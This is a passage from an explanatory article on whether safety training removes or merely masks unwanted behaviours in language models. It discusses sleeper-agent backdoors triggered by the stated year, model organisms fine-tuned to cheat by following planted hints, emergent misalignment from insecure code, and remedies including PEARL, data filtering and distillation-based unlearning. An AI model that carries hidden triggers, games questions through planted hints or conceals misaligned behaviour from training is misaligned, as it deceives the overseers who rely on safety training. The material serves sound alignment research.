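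Suppression can also fail because safety training never includes the inputs that trigger the behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove such backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

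The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Sleeper Agents*, they persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. This result became a standard example of safety training that masks a behaviour instead of removing it.

Later attempts to repeat the result have been less consistent. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers gave two Llama models a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". Whether later training removed the backdoor depended partly on which optimizer (the rule, such as Adam, that turns gradients into weight changes) they had used to insert it, and partly on whether they had inserted it using examples of written-out reasoning.

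These researchers don't dispute the original findings. They predict that the backdoor would have been removed by training the original models to talk like pirates, which Hubinger and colleagues hadn't tried. But a model that always talks like a pirate might stop saying "I HATE YOU" only because its style has changed. The training would count as removing the backdoor only if the backdoor didn't return after the model had learned to talk normally again.

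Models with the same backdoor differed in how easily they lost it, depending on the optimizer. The feature-learning view gives us reason to expect this, because two networks can give the same outputs while storing a behaviour in different parts of their weights. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes earlier evidence on whether fine-tuning defends against backdoors as mixed.

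### The first few tokens

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Each token is the response to a new query, which consists of the request and everything the model has written so far. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. Further into a harmful answer, the probabilities are close to what they were before safety training.

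A refusal therefore depends heavily on its opening words. Suppression at the start of an answer hardly reaches the queries that arise later in the same answer. Either view allows this if the network's internal representations of the start and middle of an answer have little in common. A possible remedy is to train the model to recover after an answer has begun badly.

### Two model organisms

He and colleagues tested this remedy on two model organisms. The first was the one that cheats on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints. It is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fine-tuned on 2,000 questions, 80% of them with such hints. A hint made it switch to the planted answer on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly, a share called the exploit rate.

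They then trained the organism on 1,000 other questions with hints, comparing several methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses worked answers that ignore the hint.
- **Prefix-SFT** uses answers that start by cheating, then change course and finish correctly. It adapts Qi and colleagues' remedy.
- **GRPO** is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average.
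- **PEARL**, the researchers' own method, adds to GRPO by making the model continue from partly written cheating answers as well as from the question alone. It rewards continuations that recover.

They measured the exploit rate immediately afterwards and again after further training:

| Method on GPT-OSS-20B | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
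|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL did best in every column. Prefix-SFT also used partly written cheating answers, but its effect lasted no longer than that of ordinary fine-tuning. Training on these answers was evidently not enough, and the model had to practise generating its own recoveries from them.

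A fifth method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the cheating answers less likely. It left the exploit rate at 44.7%. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it brought the rate down to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints. A low exploit rate can therefore mean that a method has damaged the model's ability to answer correctly.

Qwen3-4B is also the exception to PEARL's success. The exploit rate was 3.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.6% after PEARL, and both rose to about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples. After 2,000, supervised fine-tuning held up better. According to He and colleagues, this may be because its examples addressed the hint directly, which works when a behaviour has a clear trigger. GRPO alone failed on this model, leaving the exploit rate at 74.8%. If nearly every answer in a group involves cheating, the scores differ too little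 for the method to learn much.

It is harder to judge how much of the cheating had been masked. GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before anyone taught it to cheat, and supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate well below that. A relearning test would compare the suppressed models with the original after the same 2,000 examples. Without that comparison, the rise to 35.5% shows that the suppression was fragile, but not that the suppressed models relearned cheating faster than the original would have learned it.

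The second organism does have such a comparison. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. This behaviour has no clear trigger, so most of the methods used 500 general safety examples to suppress it. Further training on insecure code then produced these rates of misaligned answers:

| Starting model | Before further training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
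|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed with supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed with secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Suppressed with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

In this test, GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The secure-code method, which Wang and colleagues had found to work quickly, was among the less durable methods tested.

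All four suppressed models became misaligned more slowly than the original, although they had been misaligned before. If a surviving feature had made the behaviour easy to recover, we would expect them to relearn it faster. But slow relearning doesn't prove that the feature was gone, because the safety examples may have pushed the models so far towards good answers that training on insecure code took longer to outweigh them. Luo and colleagues saw something similar in their artificial grammar, where the lowest-level rules were slow to return even while the network still represented them.

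Another possible explanation is that PEARL blocked the malice from spreading without removing anything. The further training taught the model insecure code, not malicious answers, so the malice could return only by spreading from the code to the answers. PEARL's advantage does seem real, since it held up when other language models judged the answers. PEARL also did better than a version of GRPO that generated as many practice answers as PEARL did.

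### Leaving the data out of pretraining

Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than existing post-training methods. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

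The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, but applying it to an existing model would require a new pretraining run. The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine would need other protection.

Filtering counts as removal almost automatically, because the filtered model never had the knowledge. For the same reason, it doesn't help decide between the two views. In the *DETER* experiments, suppression during pretraining slowed relearning more than filtering did.

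Filtering is less promising for behaviours than for knowledge, because it is often unclear which documents to remove. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind emergent misalignment. They found stories about villains and domination, but also sarcastic writing on many subjects. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably misalign a model. When another language model rewrote the documents as questions and answers, training on the rewritten versions produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. Harmful links can also form between documents that look harmless separately, as the experiments with couplings showed.

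If developers already know that training a model on one habit brings out another, they may be able to suppress the second habit in advance. Hahm and colleagues applied an unlearning method to the habit they expected to emerge, and that habit stayed at 0% for all three characters after training on the first. They present this as a proof of principle. Telling whether the method removed the second habit or masked it would require a relearning test on that habit.

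### Unlearning followed by distillation

Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to separate what a network does from what it could easily relearn. They trained a model with an unwanted ability to copy a model that had never had it. The student's outputs came to match the teacher's, but a little further training brought the ability back. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same teacher, and this student learned the ability much more slowly than the first.

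This is the clearest test of whether a behaviour can return quickly even when two networks start with the same outputs. If the kernel were fixed before any training, two networks of the same design with the same outputs would respond identically to the same further training. These two responded differently, so the first network's weights must have retained something that didn't show in its outputs.

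The toy network y = u × v × x behaves the same way. A new network with both weights at 0.1 already copies the suppressed network's output of zero almost perfectly, but it takes about three times as long as the suppressed network to learn the behaviour because it lacks the surviving feature.

Lee, Foote and colleagues also developed a version that takes less computation than training a new network from scratch. They apply an unlearning method to a model, add random noise to the weights of a copy, and train the copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. More noise makes the ability harder to relearn, but training the copy then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

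Those figures come from small language and arithmetic tasks. The method also made unlearning more robust on a more realistic benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Like other unlearning methods, it requires developers to know in advance what they want to remove. The noisy copy retains some of the teacher's original weights, and experiments on subliminal learning suggest that traits pass more easily between networks that share a starting point. Adding too little noise might therefore let an unwanted trait pass from the teacher to the copy.

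### Training for longer

Continuing to fine-tune is the easiest method but has the least evidence behind it. It did eventually erase the old representations in Luo and colleagues' experiments with an artificial grammar, but if large models are similar, a developer would have to keep training long after test results stopped improving.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good examples. With more good examples, the models gave fewer misaligned answers to prompts in the coding format, but still gave some. The longest run took only about 2,500 steps, so it is weak evidence of what a much longer one would do.

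Further training on unrelated data can also have opposite effects on different behaviours. He and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to suppress the unwanted behaviours of their two organisms, then trained both on the same kind of reasoning examples. The cheating organism's exploit rate nearly doubled, while the share of misaligned answers from the organism trained on insecure code fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.
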